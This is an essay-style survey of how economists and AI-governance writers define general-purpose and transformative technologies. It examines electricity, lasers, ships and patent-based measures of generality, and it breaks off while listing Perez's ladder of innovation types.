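# Transformative and General-Purpose Technologies: What Separates Them, and When a Technology Reaches the Critical Systems of Society

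## The two terms and the question they raise

Economists call a technology general-purpose when people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it makes many further inventions possible. A technology is transformative when it changes society greatly, however wide or narrow its uses. Writers on artificial intelligence often apply both labels to AI, but a few older technologies fit only one of them.

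Electricity is both general-purpose and transformative. It powers most of a modern economy, and it made possible the computer and then the internet, which changed how people work and conduct politics. Nuclear weapons have a very narrow use, but they changed war and relations between great powers. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) gives them as an example of a technology that transformed something important without being general-purpose, and adds that few people would call nuclear power general-purpose either.

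Lasers, by contrast, have many uses, from astronomy to shops and hospitals, and many later inventions could not exist without them, but the economy absorbed them with little upheaval. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, attribute this to lasers fitting the economic structure already in place. The economic historian Alexander Field used the felt-tip pen to challenge the whole idea of general-purpose technologies, since the pen has many purposes but improved only slightly on what people already had. Bekar and colleagues exclude the pen because it has too many close substitutes, but Field's example does show that a technology can have many uses without being important.

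### Some economic terms

In this literature "technology" means knowledge. Bekar and colleagues, for instance, use "bronze" as shorthand for knowing how to make bronze and what to do with it. Tools, trained people, the layout of a factory floor and legal inventions like the limited company all embody such knowledge. A major technology therefore rarely has a single date of invention. Electricity as a source of power required the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line, among other things, and Bekar and colleagues decline to call any one of them the critical invention.

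Two things are complements when having more of one, or a better version of it, makes the other more valuable. Good roads, for example, make cars more valuable. Electric power made it worthwhile to give each machine in a factory its own motor, and factories full of motors then needed more electric power. Innovational complementarity is this same relationship applied to invention. An improvement in one technology makes inventors more productive in the sectors that use it, and their inventions make it more worthwhile to improve the original technology.

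A spillover is a benefit or cost that a decision creates for people other than those who made it. A firm that builds a better motor earns money by selling it, but does not capture all that its customers gain by redesigning their factories around the motor, and captures even less of what those customers' own customers gain.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a given period, usually a year. It can grow because people work more hours or because firms install more equipment, so economists who want to isolate technical progress look at total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The usual starting point is the equation

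Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. Under standard assumptions the growth of A is what remains after subtracting the contributions of the inputs:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and α is one third. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity.

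That remainder is a crude measure because it reduces every technology in use to one number. In models built this way, a better technology has to raise output and productivity at the same time. Economists then found periods when technology advanced but measured productivity did not rise with it, which they named the productivity paradox. Bekar and colleagues point out that these models could not be used to study the paradox because they assumed it could not happen.

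It also matters whether a technology raises the level of productivity or its rate of growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to explain the difference. Productivity grew faster while homes and workplaces were adopting the bulb. Once nearly everyone had it, output per hour was permanently higher but went back to growing at its old pace. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect growth for longer because they keep leading to new inventions.

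### Where the labels come from

According to Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg seem to have introduced the term "general-purpose technology". In an article circulated as a working paper in 1992 and published in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that a few technologies drive whole eras of growth. They identified these technologies by their potential for use in a wide range of sectors and their capacity to keep improving.

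A loop ties the two properties together, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. When engineers improve the electric motor, for example, research becomes more productive in the industries that use motors. Those industries invent new machines and new ways of running a factory, which prompt motor makers to innovate further, and the loop starts again. Invention in a single field tends to bring diminishing returns, and the loop works against that tendency. It also explains why Bresnahan and Trajtenberg insisted that the gains from electric motors went well beyond cheaper energy.

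The idea is older than the term "general-purpose technology", which caught on after a 1995 article. In 1988 Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez described constellations of key technologies with a structure that supports them, and in 1990 Joel Mokyr wrote about rare "macroinventions" followed by streams of "microinventions". Citations to the 1995 article rose until 2010, levelled off until 2016 and then rose again. Agrawal and colleagues observe that many of the newer papers citing it discuss whether AI is a general-purpose technology.

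The term "transformative AI" came out of philanthropy. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its staff judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply, and they liked to ask what the largest imaginable impact would be. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) pursued that question by asking what the most significant developments in history had been and whether AI could compare. He therefore defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

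Karnofsky conceded that this left a great deal to judgement and supplied a longer definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
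- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. Karnofsky wanted a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. The looser term was meant to include a system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, because such a system might speed up science enormously and still lack many ordinary human abilities.

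Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. He attributed this partly to fashionable talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller.

By then other writers had defined the term differently. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, used it for advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and opened the same document by calling AI "a potent general purpose technology". Michael Horowitz, also in 2018, used it for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, in 2019, used it for advanced systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who compare these definitions with Karnofsky's, ask what makes a change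 in wealth "radical" and what lies between playing a video game and superintelligence. Even the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves it unclear which impacts would count as comparable.

Some authors use the two labels for successive stages. Dafoe (2022) expects AI, as a general-purpose technology, to bring broad and deep changes in the coming years, and thinks its effects could go much further in the coming decades, possibly exceeding those of the nuclear or industrial revolution. On that view, a technology can be general-purpose well before anyone knows whether it will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

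### How far the definitions diverge

Matthijs Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* and grouped them by whether they focus on the form of the system, the technical path to it, its impact on society, or particular dangerous capabilities. "Transformative AI" and "general-purpose technology" are both in the group about impact on society.

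Maas lists six definitions of transformative AI alone, including Karnofsky's and Horowitz's. A third requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. A fourth requires only AI powerful enough to bring a "qualitatively different future", and a fifth only advances that could affect society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition requires the potential for practically irreversible change that is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life. They consider change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it, even with the knowledge and resources available.

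These definitions differ enough that two people could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is transformative. Mass surveillance is an example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI surveillance may permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent. That change would meet the fifth definition because it would be significant and hard to reverse, but it could fail the tenfold test because it need not speed up economic growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that it falls far short of the agricultural or industrial revolution, while Karnofsky allowed that a dramatic leap in surveillance might qualify, depending on how it played out.

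"General-purpose technology" has also shifted in meaning. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg started from how a technology spreads and improves. Under one definition in Maas's list, AI is instead general-purpose if its impact on the world is unusually broad and deep, like that of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Used this way, the term is close to a synonym for "transformative".

### Features and effects

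This disorder arises because some definitions are based on features of the technology and others on its effects on society. The features include which sectors use it, whether it is still improving, and which inventions depend on it. The effects include faster growth and a changed balance of military power.

Economists disagree about whether to define general-purpose technologies by their generality or by their effects. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, rank electricity and information technology as perhaps the two most important cases to date. Their definition, as Bekar and colleagues quote it, requires a technology "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues object that this assumes what researchers ought to find out. If the class includes only technologies with large aggregate effects, nobody can ask whether general-purpose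 technologies always have such effects, or why some, such as lasers, do not. This objection seems right, because studying how generality leads to upheaval requires keeping the two separate at the outset.

Features also have a practical advantage, because an investigator can look for them while the technology is still spreading. The advantage has limits. Bekar and colleagues hold that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no identifiable moment when it became one. Early observers sometimes see a technology's potential, as they did with biotechnology, but the range of the computer's uses surprised people.

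Effects take longer to establish. Maas warns that observers may be able to call AI "transformative" only in retrospect, after it has spread through the economy. Even then, its effects may be hard to measure. Cave and colleagues studied five past technologies and found that researchers commonly lack a suitable base case, meaning an estimate of how the economy would have fared otherwise. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. If so, observers who wait for a technology's effects may recognize them long after they could have influenced them.

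Writers on AI often get around the delay with a word like "potential" or "may". Zhang and Dafoe's definition covers systems whose impacts *may* be as profound as those of the industrial revolution, so it can apply today. But it depends on a forecast, so people with different forecasts will apply it differently. Karnofsky's test about jobs and wages is a better compromise because it describes what AI systems can do, which someone could in principle check before the economy has changed.

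Lawmakers face the opposite risk, because a feature that is easy to check can stop matching what they want to regulate. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", identified by processing speed. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and Maas reports that the controls still grew steadily less effective. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit.

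### Reaching what the rest of society depends on

Neither label settles whether a society has come to depend on a technology, or for what. Felt-tip pens are in every ministry and hospital, but if they vanished tomorrow, the staff would write with something else. Electricity is in the same buildings, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that an attempt to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because health care and international trade would break down. The two technologies differ in substitutability, or how easily users could replace a technology or its supplier, and in the importance of the work that would stop. A count of users would not show these differences.

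A critical function, such as supplying power or settling payments, is one whose failure would seriously damage the economy, public safety, security or government. A technology reaches the critical parts of society when functions like these come to rely on it. This can happen without any visible jump in GDP, and it can happen in one domain but hardly at all in another. Jade Leung's term "strategic general-purpose technology", which Maas includes in the list, covers technologies that promise vast economic value and can also substantially affect national security. Electricity fits both parts of that description. Nuclear weapons fit only the security part, because they became central to the defence of the states that hold them but left the payment of wages and the collection of taxes largely unchanged.

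## What makes a technology general-purpose

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg characterize general-purpose technologies by three features: pervasive use across sectors, continuing improvement and innovational complementarity. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) finds much the same features in most later work, but far less agreement on how to measure them.

General-purpose technologies differ from other widely used goods in their innovational complementarity, which means that improving them makes engineers in other industries more inventive. Almost every industry buys paint, and paint has improved a good deal, but better paint has little of this effect.

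### Why both sides invest too little

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one sector produces the technology and chooses its quality, z. Each sector that uses it, a, chooses how much to invent around it, T_a. For electricity, that might mean designing a machine with its own motor. If V_a is what sector a gains, innovational complementarity is the assumption that

∂²V_a / ∂z ∂T_a > 0

An extra unit of inventive effort in sector a earns a higher return when the quality of the underlying technology is higher. The technology's producer also gains more from improving it when customers have invented more around it, because those customers will pay more for a better version. Each side therefore has a reaction function, a rule that gives its best choice for every choice the other side might make. Both functions slope upwards, so more effort on one side leads to more on the other, until neither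 side wants to change its choice.

It stops too early. Each side pays the full cost of its own effort and receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose an upgrade would cost its producer 6, and each of 4 user sectors could spend 2 on inventions that build on it, gain 5, and pay the producer 1. The payments are transfers, so they don't affect the net social gain, which is 4 × (5 − 2) − 6 = 6. But the producer would earn only 4 after spending 6, so it declines. With 7 sectors, the producer would make a profit of 1 and go ahead, and the net social gain would be 15. Society would gain from the upgrade with 3 or more sectors, but the producer would lose money on it with 3, 4 or 5, and so would not make it.

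Users hold back for the same reason. In the case with 7 sectors, suppose that inventing costs 4.5 instead of 2 in two of them. Each would lose 0.5 after paying the producer, so both stay out. The producer now expects only 5 and cancels the upgrade, and the other five sectors each lose a gain of 2. If all seven had taken part, the net social gain would have been 10.

The producer could try charging more. With 4 sectors, a price of 2 would bring in 8 and still leave each sector with a gain of 1. But once a sector has spent its own 2, it cannot recover that money, and it would then pay anything up to 5 for the upgrade. A sector that expects the producer to take advantage of this will not spend the 2 in the first place. A contract that fixed the price in advance would help, but it is hard to write one for inventions that do not exist yet. Outside money can also start the process. With 4 sectors,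 a subsidy of slightly more than 2 would secure a social gain of 6.

The 2 that each sector spends is the cost of what economists call co-invention, which means devising the new products, processes and ways of organising that make the technology useful. Agrawal and colleagues review evidence that this cost varies widely between users. For example, electronic medical records eventually cut costs in American hospitals with plenty of health-technology workers nearby, but hospitals without such workers still had substantially higher costs six years after adopting the records.

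The gain also varies. A survey of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000 found that those in larger cities were more likely to have advanced internet software, such as systems for managing customers, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to the expertise available in cities. Establishments in smaller places were slightly more likely to have email and web browsing, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to the greater value of cheap communication to remote firms. They think research on general-purpose technologies has paid too much attention to the costs of adoption and too little to what each technology is good for.

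### Six characteristics, applied to electricity

The model begins with a technology that already has the right features. To decide whether a real technology has them, Bekar and colleagues use a list of six characteristics. Their main example is electricity.

1. It has complementarities with the technologies that define and support it. Cheap generation made transmission networks worth building, and electricity developed alongside the steam and hydroelectric plants that produced it.
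2. It has complementarities with the technologies it enables. Electricity made it possible to give each factory machine its own motor. It also led to a long line of household goods, some of them wholly new and some, like the washing machine, mechanised versions of things people had worked by hand or foot.
3. The technologies it enables typically include some that transform society, politics and the economy. Electric motors helped to make Ford's assembly line possible, the assembly line produced the family car, and the car helped to create the suburb.
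4. It has no close substitutes. Bekar and colleagues imagine removing electricity and letting everyone turn to the next best thing. Semaphore and fast mail could stand in for the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer or the electron microscope.
5. It has a wide array of applications. One way to see them is to notice what stops working when a whole city loses power.
6. It starts out crude and grows more complex. People had studied electricity and magnetism for some two centuries before the telegraph, and electricity became a general source of power only later. Uses such as electroplating then took decades to develop.

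For the fourth characteristic, Bekar and colleagues require that no other combination of technologies could produce the application and that the application would fail completely without the technology. They suggest counting the inventions that would disappear without electricity as a rough measure of how general-purpose it has become.

Many technologies start with some of this potential and never realise it. Hydrogen fuel cells could serve many purposes, but when Bekar and colleagues wrote, engineers had not made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt. A technology's potential also depends on which other technologies exist to combine with it.

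Bekar and colleagues' list leaves out two of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's ideas. The first is the greater emphasis on productivity, which Bekar and colleagues treat as a possible consequence. The second is that a general-purpose technology often supplies a single generic function. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg said the steam engine's was rotary motion, but historians objected that early steam engines moved back and forth, and that people had known for centuries how to convert between the two kinds of motion. One could equally say that the steam engine's function was to supply power away from rivers. Bekar and colleagues drop the idea to avoid such arguments, and because many lesser technologies also have a generic function.

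The third characteristic conflicts with Bekar and colleagues' insistence on defining general-purpose technologies by their features rather than their effects, because it concerns inventions that transform society. They write "typically", which allows exceptions, but they also say that identifying a general-purpose technology requires some items that clearly belong under this heading. It is hard to see what those items would be for lasers, which they count as general-purpose even though lasers caused little upheaval. Anyone asking whether general-purpose technologies transform society would do better to leave the third characteristic out, as Bekar and colleagues do in their own short definitions.

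### Many uses, or one use everywhere

Two definitions of a general-purpose technology differ by only a few words. The narrower one requires that the technology "has many uses across most of the economy". The wider one requires only that it "is widely used across most of the economy", even if it does only one thing. Both also require the technology to keep gaining in efficiency and range of use, and to enable a cascade of further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity meets both definitions. Printing with movable type, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship meet only the wider one.

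The ship is the hardest of these to accept as a general-purpose technology, so Bekar and colleagues check it against all six characteristics. It grew out of centuries of shipbuilding. Its builders combined three known kinds of sail and replaced overlapping hull planks with planks laid edge to edge and sealed, which made long voyages in rough seas much safer. It had no substitute for crossing oceans until the iron steamship of the nineteenth century. The trade it carried made new institutions worth inventing, such as marine insurance and the joint-stock company, in which many investors share the risk of a venture. The ship also made European colonialism in the Americas possible, and with it the trade in enslaved people from West Africa.

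Some of its consequences had little to do with shipping. When Columbus crossed the Atlantic, the navigators found their compasses drifting away from true north. The problem drew attention to magnetism, and in 1600 William Gilbert proposed that the earth is a giant magnet. Bekar and colleagues count this as an early step towards the dynamo.

Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book in which Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar developed their approach, questions where a list of general-purpose technologies should end. A general-purpose technology is a technique that complements many others, but readers have to decide for themselves how many are enough. The book includes ships but omits the screw, which complements almost any mechanical device. Mokyr sees no obvious reason to exclude the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing if the engine and the wheel are included. He also doubts that "factory production", which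 the book lists as an organisational general-purpose technology, is a technique at all.

Mokyr traces the trouble to confusing inputs that have many uses with outputs that have many uses. Electric power and microprocessors go directly into the making of other goods. A ship produces only transport and a printing press produces only copies, although people can transport or print almost anything. The distinction is real, but it matters less in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, which depends on whether improving a technology makes its users more inventive. Cheaper and safer voyages, for example, made merchants and insurers more inventive.

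Bekar and colleagues resolve some of the borderline cases by separating technologies from general-purpose principles, which are ideas that people use to develop many technologies. For example, mechanical advantage is a principle, whereas knowing how to make a lever that exploits it is a technology. This distinction keeps ideas like mechanical advantage off the list, but it doesn't exclude the lever, so it doesn't answer Mokyr's question about the lever.

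How many technologies count as general-purpose depends partly on what a researcher wants to study. Some economists recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, with more dispute, information technology. Bekar and colleagues prefer a longer list because they want to study how such technologies compete and combine, as biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics do now, and they couldn't do that with only one technology per era. That is a sensible reason for an economist building models, but it makes membership of the longer list a weaker distinction.

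### The cotton gin and the felt-tip pen

Field also questions why historians should care whether a technology is general-purpose. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, has one purpose, but Field thinks it arguably had large effects on total factor productivity and on much else. He treats the felt-tip pen as the opposite case, a product with many uses but little economic effect. Field judges inventions partly by their social saving, which is how much more it would have cost to do the same work by the next best method. By that standard, a single-purpose machine can easily matter more than a general-purpose one.

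Bekar and colleagues concede the point about the cotton gin. Nothing in their theory prevents other technologies from having the same effects as general-purpose ones. They answer that the felt-tip pen lacks the fourth characteristic.

Requiring that a technology have no close substitutes does exclude the pen, since anyone without one can use a pencil. But asking whether a technology has close substitutes means asking how much people would lose without it, which is nearly the same as asking for its social saving. Bekar and colleagues therefore exclude trivial inventions by using a standard close to Field's own. Field was right that a count of uses does not provide that standard.

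The test is also hard to apply consistently. A mill owner on a good river could use a water wheel instead of a steam engine, but steam had no close substitute where there was no river. If lacking a close substitute in some uses is enough, the felt-tip pen also passes, because it has none for writing on a whiteboard. Applying the test therefore requires judgement about how many uses must lack a substitute and how important those uses are.

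The screw is a harder case than the pen. Bekar and colleagues say that one could list all the uses of screws and show that each has a close enough substitute, but they do not provide the list. Nails, rivets and glue can replace a screw that holds two boards together. A substitute is much less obvious for the long screw that moves a lathe's cutting tool by exact amounts.

Field also doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to justify a single category. Bekar and colleagues reply that economists often divide a continuous range into classes, such as monopolies and oligopolies, even though no exact number of competitors separates one kind of market from another. Such classes are useful for only some questions. This seems a fair answer, as long as nobody treats the class as a ranking. The definition covers technologies that make other inventions possible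 across the economy, so the label alone is not enough evidence that a technology is hugely important.

### Testing generality with patents

Going through six characteristics takes a great deal of historical research, and some economists have looked for a number instead. Patents are the obvious place to find one, because each patent cites earlier patents and patent offices sort inventions into technological classes. If inventors in many different classes cite a patent, the invention looks general. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001), in *The NBER Patent Citation Data File*, described a large database of American patents that includes an index of generality. Such an index usually takes the form

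G = 1 − Σ s_j²

where s_j is the share of a patent's citations that come from class j. If all the citations come from one class, G is 0. If they divide equally between two classes, G is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and if they divide equally among ten, it is 0.9.

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, applied this kind of test to electricity. They sorted a sample of 1920s American patents owned by publicly traded companies into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, and examined how patents from 1976 to 2002 cited them.

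The number of electrical patents grew fastest in the 1920s, and they rarely cited earlier patents, which suggests that the inventions were very new. But they had lower generality scores and received fewer citations each than other patents. Their citations also came sooner and then tailed off, which Moser and Nicholas read as a sign that the knowledge went out of date faster. Chemical patents were more general. Moser and Nicholas concluded that their results contradict the view of electricity as a general-purpose technology.

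Bekar and colleagues raise several objections to this conclusion. By 1976 almost every activity in rich countries depended on electricity, so an index that doesn't show its generality in those years must be measuring something else. An inventor who patents a vacuum cleaner or a radio has no reason to cite the patents behind the electricity supply, and people cite a technology less as it becomes more ordinary. Much of the redesign of factories around electric motors never produced a patent. Moser and Nicholas also had to leave out computers and communications, two of the largest uses of electricity, for lack of data.

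An invention's class can be disputed. One of the most general inventions in the sample was Fuller's electric contact, which depended on the discovery that alloys of silver and copper withstand heat and arcing better. Moser and Nicholas emphasised the chemical discovery, but Bekar and colleagues reply that an electric contact is part of electrical technology even if making it required a discovery about alloys.

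These objections are convincing, but Bekar and colleagues add a broader one that is less convincing. They argue that evidence can establish that electricity is a general-purpose technology but can never refute it. They compare this to the philosopher Karl Popper's example of angels: finding one would prove that angels exist, but failing to find one proves nothing, because one may have looked in the wrong place. But everyone knows where to find electricity, and the dispute is about its properties. Bekar and colleagues also rule out the felt-tip pen after listing its uses, and they admit that a candidate becomes doubtful if nobody can find evidence for all six characteristics. The weakness of Moser and Nicholas's evidence is reason enough to reject their conclusion.

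Citation tests on old inventions assume that citations fully capture the knowledge in a patent and that the citation trail survives for decades. Petralia avoided both assumptions by studying American patents from the period when electricity was spreading with different measures, one for each of the three features.

Petralia measured continuing improvement by the growth of patenting. Electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 1 per cent of patents in 1850 to almost 10 per cent in 1930, growing faster than any other broad category.

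To measure pervasiveness, an algorithm searched the text of patents outside the electrical category for electrical terms. The terms appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the other technological classes in 1850 and in more than 80 per cent by the end of the 1930s. Petralia illustrates the advantage of searching text over using citations with a magnetic tape recorder that Ampex patented in 1960. The patent's main class is in computing and communications, and it cites only patents from that category and from mechanical technology. A citation index would therefore miss its dependence on electrical components, which is clear from its wording.

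Petralia measured innovational complementarity by counting how many non-electrical classes appeared together with electrical ones on the same patent. The tape recorder also illustrates this, because recording a wider range of frequencies required better control of the tape's motion, and examiners put the two improvements in different classes. Electrical technology began with very few such pairings but had the most of any category by the early 1920s.

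Petralia concludes that electricity meets all three criteria. The evidence is better suited to the question than Moser and Nicholas's, but it has weak points. A class can contain electrical words without depending much on electricity. Petralia also ran the word search only for electricity, so it does not show whether chemical terms spread just as widely, and Moser and Nicholas had claimed that chemistry was more general. The count of pairings does compare categories, but it slightly favours electricity because the electrical category contains the fewest classes and so has the most outside classes to pair with.

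Citation measures have trouble recognising information technology as well as electricity. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, used three million American patents from 1967 to 1999 and combined generality with the number of citations and the growth of patent classes. They also applied these measures to the later patents that did the citing. Computing and communications grew fast after the 1980s, but in Petralia's assessment the indicators as a whole did not match what the theory predicts for information technology. If a method can identify neither electricity nor computers, it is much more likely that the method is faulty than that no technology satisfies the theory, because so many inventions plainly need both electricity and computers.

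Patents are more useful for estimating the minimum generality of a technology. Feldman and Yoon used them to argue that the Cohen–Boyer method of recombining genetic material has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. The connections they found are evidence of generality. When patents reveal few connections, others may exist in inventions that nobody patented or in patents that did not cite their sources.

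Other researchers have studied productivity instead of patents. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* responds to Moser and Nicholas with data on Swedish industry. It uses cointegration analysis, a statistical test of whether two quantities that both drift over time have a stable long-run relationship. Electrification clearly raised energy productivity in the broad industrial branches that used electricity for several purposes.

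Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electrical power. They took this as a reason to doubt the whole theory. But Bekar and colleagues point out that the expectation of such a boost comes mostly from an early group of models that economists designed to produce a slowdown followed by a surge. If a technology is general-purpose because of who uses it and what they invent with it, the lack of a surge in five countries' factories is evidence about electricity's effects but does not disqualify it as a general-purpose technology.

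## Why some general-purpose technologies reshape society and others do not

Lasers and electricity both meet Bekar and colleagues' definition of a general-purpose technology, but only electricity is known for transforming factories and households. Bekar and colleagues explain the difference by what people already had in place when each technology arrived. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005), in *Economic Transformations*, call this the facilitating structure, meaning the equipment, firms, skills, infrastructure and institutions through which people put a technology to use. In the case of steam power, the technology is the knowledge of how to build a steam engine, while the facilitating structure includes the engine itself, the factory around it, the firm that owns both and the railway that brings the coal.

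Lipsey (2007), in *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory*, observes that any new technology requires some change in the economic structure around it, often so gradual that hardly anyone notices. A major general-purpose technology typically requires far more, including new ways of organising work, new skills, new locations for industry and new infrastructure. Lipsey speaks of revolutions only when changes occur on this scale. On this account, a technology spreads quietly if firms can use it well in their present buildings, with their present staff and under present laws. If they cannot, those things have to change, and people experience that change as the transformation.

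Technologies changed how people organised themselves long before industry. *Economic growth related to mutually interdependent institutions and technology* (Lipsey, 2009) describes early medieval villagers who each farmed their own plot separately. The heavy plough needed a large team of animals, which was hard to turn, so villages that adopted it divided their land into long strips and scattered each family's holding among them. Villagers then had to decide together when to plough, plant and harvest, which changed how villages governed themselves.

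### Lasers

Bekar and colleagues call a technology a good fit when it improves one step in an existing arrangement and leaves the rest as it was. The laser is an example. A shop that installs a laser scanner at the till can keep its counter, cashiers and suppliers, and a surgeon who starts using a laser still works in the same operating theatre and the same profession.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Bekar and colleagues give lasers one paragraph and Lipsey gives them a footnote, and neither describes what firms changed when they adopted lasers. The argument relies on the lack of visible disruption in the wider economy, which is an unreliable sign of fit. For example, Bekar and colleagues say that railways were not clearly associated with a slowdown and surge in growth, yet railways required a great deal of rebuilding. Lipsey credits them with merging America's local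 markets into a national one. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, adds that railways, the telegraph and cheap post turned banking from isolated local institutions into national networks of branches.

Alternatively, the effects of lasers may have been too small to notice, or other technologies may have masked them. Carlaw and Lipsey built a model in which several general-purpose technologies develop at once, and in most of its simulations their effects on total output cancelled out. The arrival of a new technology visibly changed total output only if several technologies arrived or matured together, or if one was unusually powerful.

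Lasers also contributed to the information revolution, though people usually credit it to other technologies. They produce the light signals that carry internet traffic through optical fibres, and Perez lists fibre optics among that revolution's new infrastructure. So although the laser is a good example of a technology that fits into a shop or a hospital, it is a weaker example of one that did not reshape society.

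### Factory electrification

Factory electrification is much better documented. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reconstructs it from firsthand accounts by engineers and entrepreneurs.

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and down to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. If a line shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room. Fire could spread through the holes where belts passed between floors, so owners often enclosed these belts in expensive towers.

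Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and they initially changed almost nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, electricity from a dam upriver powered motors in the basement, near the steam engines they replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Electricity allowed factories to draw power from a distance, but in the early 1890s steam was usually still cheaper for large factories that could easily run their own engines. Manufacturers knew the faults of shafts and belts, but they saw the motor as a better power source for the system they already had.

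The mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding realised that the worst faults remained. Friction in the shafting still wasted power, and all the shafting still had to turn even if only a few machines were running. He proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Eventually manufacturers removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor.

Electrifying factories saved only a modest amount of energy. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine) finds that the larger gain came from reorganising the factory, which let firms produce more with the same labour and capital. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) likewise concludes that replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did little for energy efficiency, and that the main benefits came only once each machine had its own motor.

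Under the old system, the machines that needed the most power had to stand near the main shaft. With separate motors, managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Factories no longer needed belt towers, and operators no longer spent part of the day filling oilers and straightening belts. Together with new tools that could cut hardened steel, the new layouts helped make Ford's assembly line possible. Lipsey argues that the assembly line could never have developed in a steam-driven factory, and that the deepest effects of electricity came from such new processes and products rather than from cheaper power.

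The assembly line led to the family car, which led to the suburb, but suburbs also needed roads, home electricity and a building industry that could put up many houses. Perez points out that each new ring of housing then enlarged the market for cars and electrical appliances.

Manufacturers had to rearrange their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors. Suburbs grew because cheap cars made them attractive, although cars would have worked without them. Bekar and colleagues include both kinds of change when they describe general-purpose technologies as "requiring changes in, or opening opportunities for" innovation in the structures around them. A poor fit between a technology and existing structures explains only the required changes. A technology could fit every existing workplace and still give people new reasons to live, trade or fight differently, so poor fit is at best part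 of the reason some technologies reshape society.

Even in factories, productivity rose for more than one reason. Devine notes that the historian Alfred Chandler linked the gains after the First World War to the rise of large firms run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s, Ford took over mines, shipping and rail freight, and cut the time from mining ore to finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4. Much of that gain came from coordinating separate businesses, which did not depend on giving each machine its own motor. Devine thinks the shift to new forms of energy probably mattered more, but the two changes overlapped and are hard to separate.

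Computers are a second case. Lipsey reports that they added little to productivity when firms first installed them in offices designed for paper records and conversation. Firms took full advantage of computers only after they had gradually replaced their filing systems, removed layers of management and reorganised design and production.

### Techno-economic paradigms

Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez offer a rival account in which groups of technologies, rather than single ones, transform society. In Perez's version, the changes form a ladder:

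- An incremental innovation improves something that already exists, such as a better model of a television.
- A radical innovation introduces something new, such as television itself.
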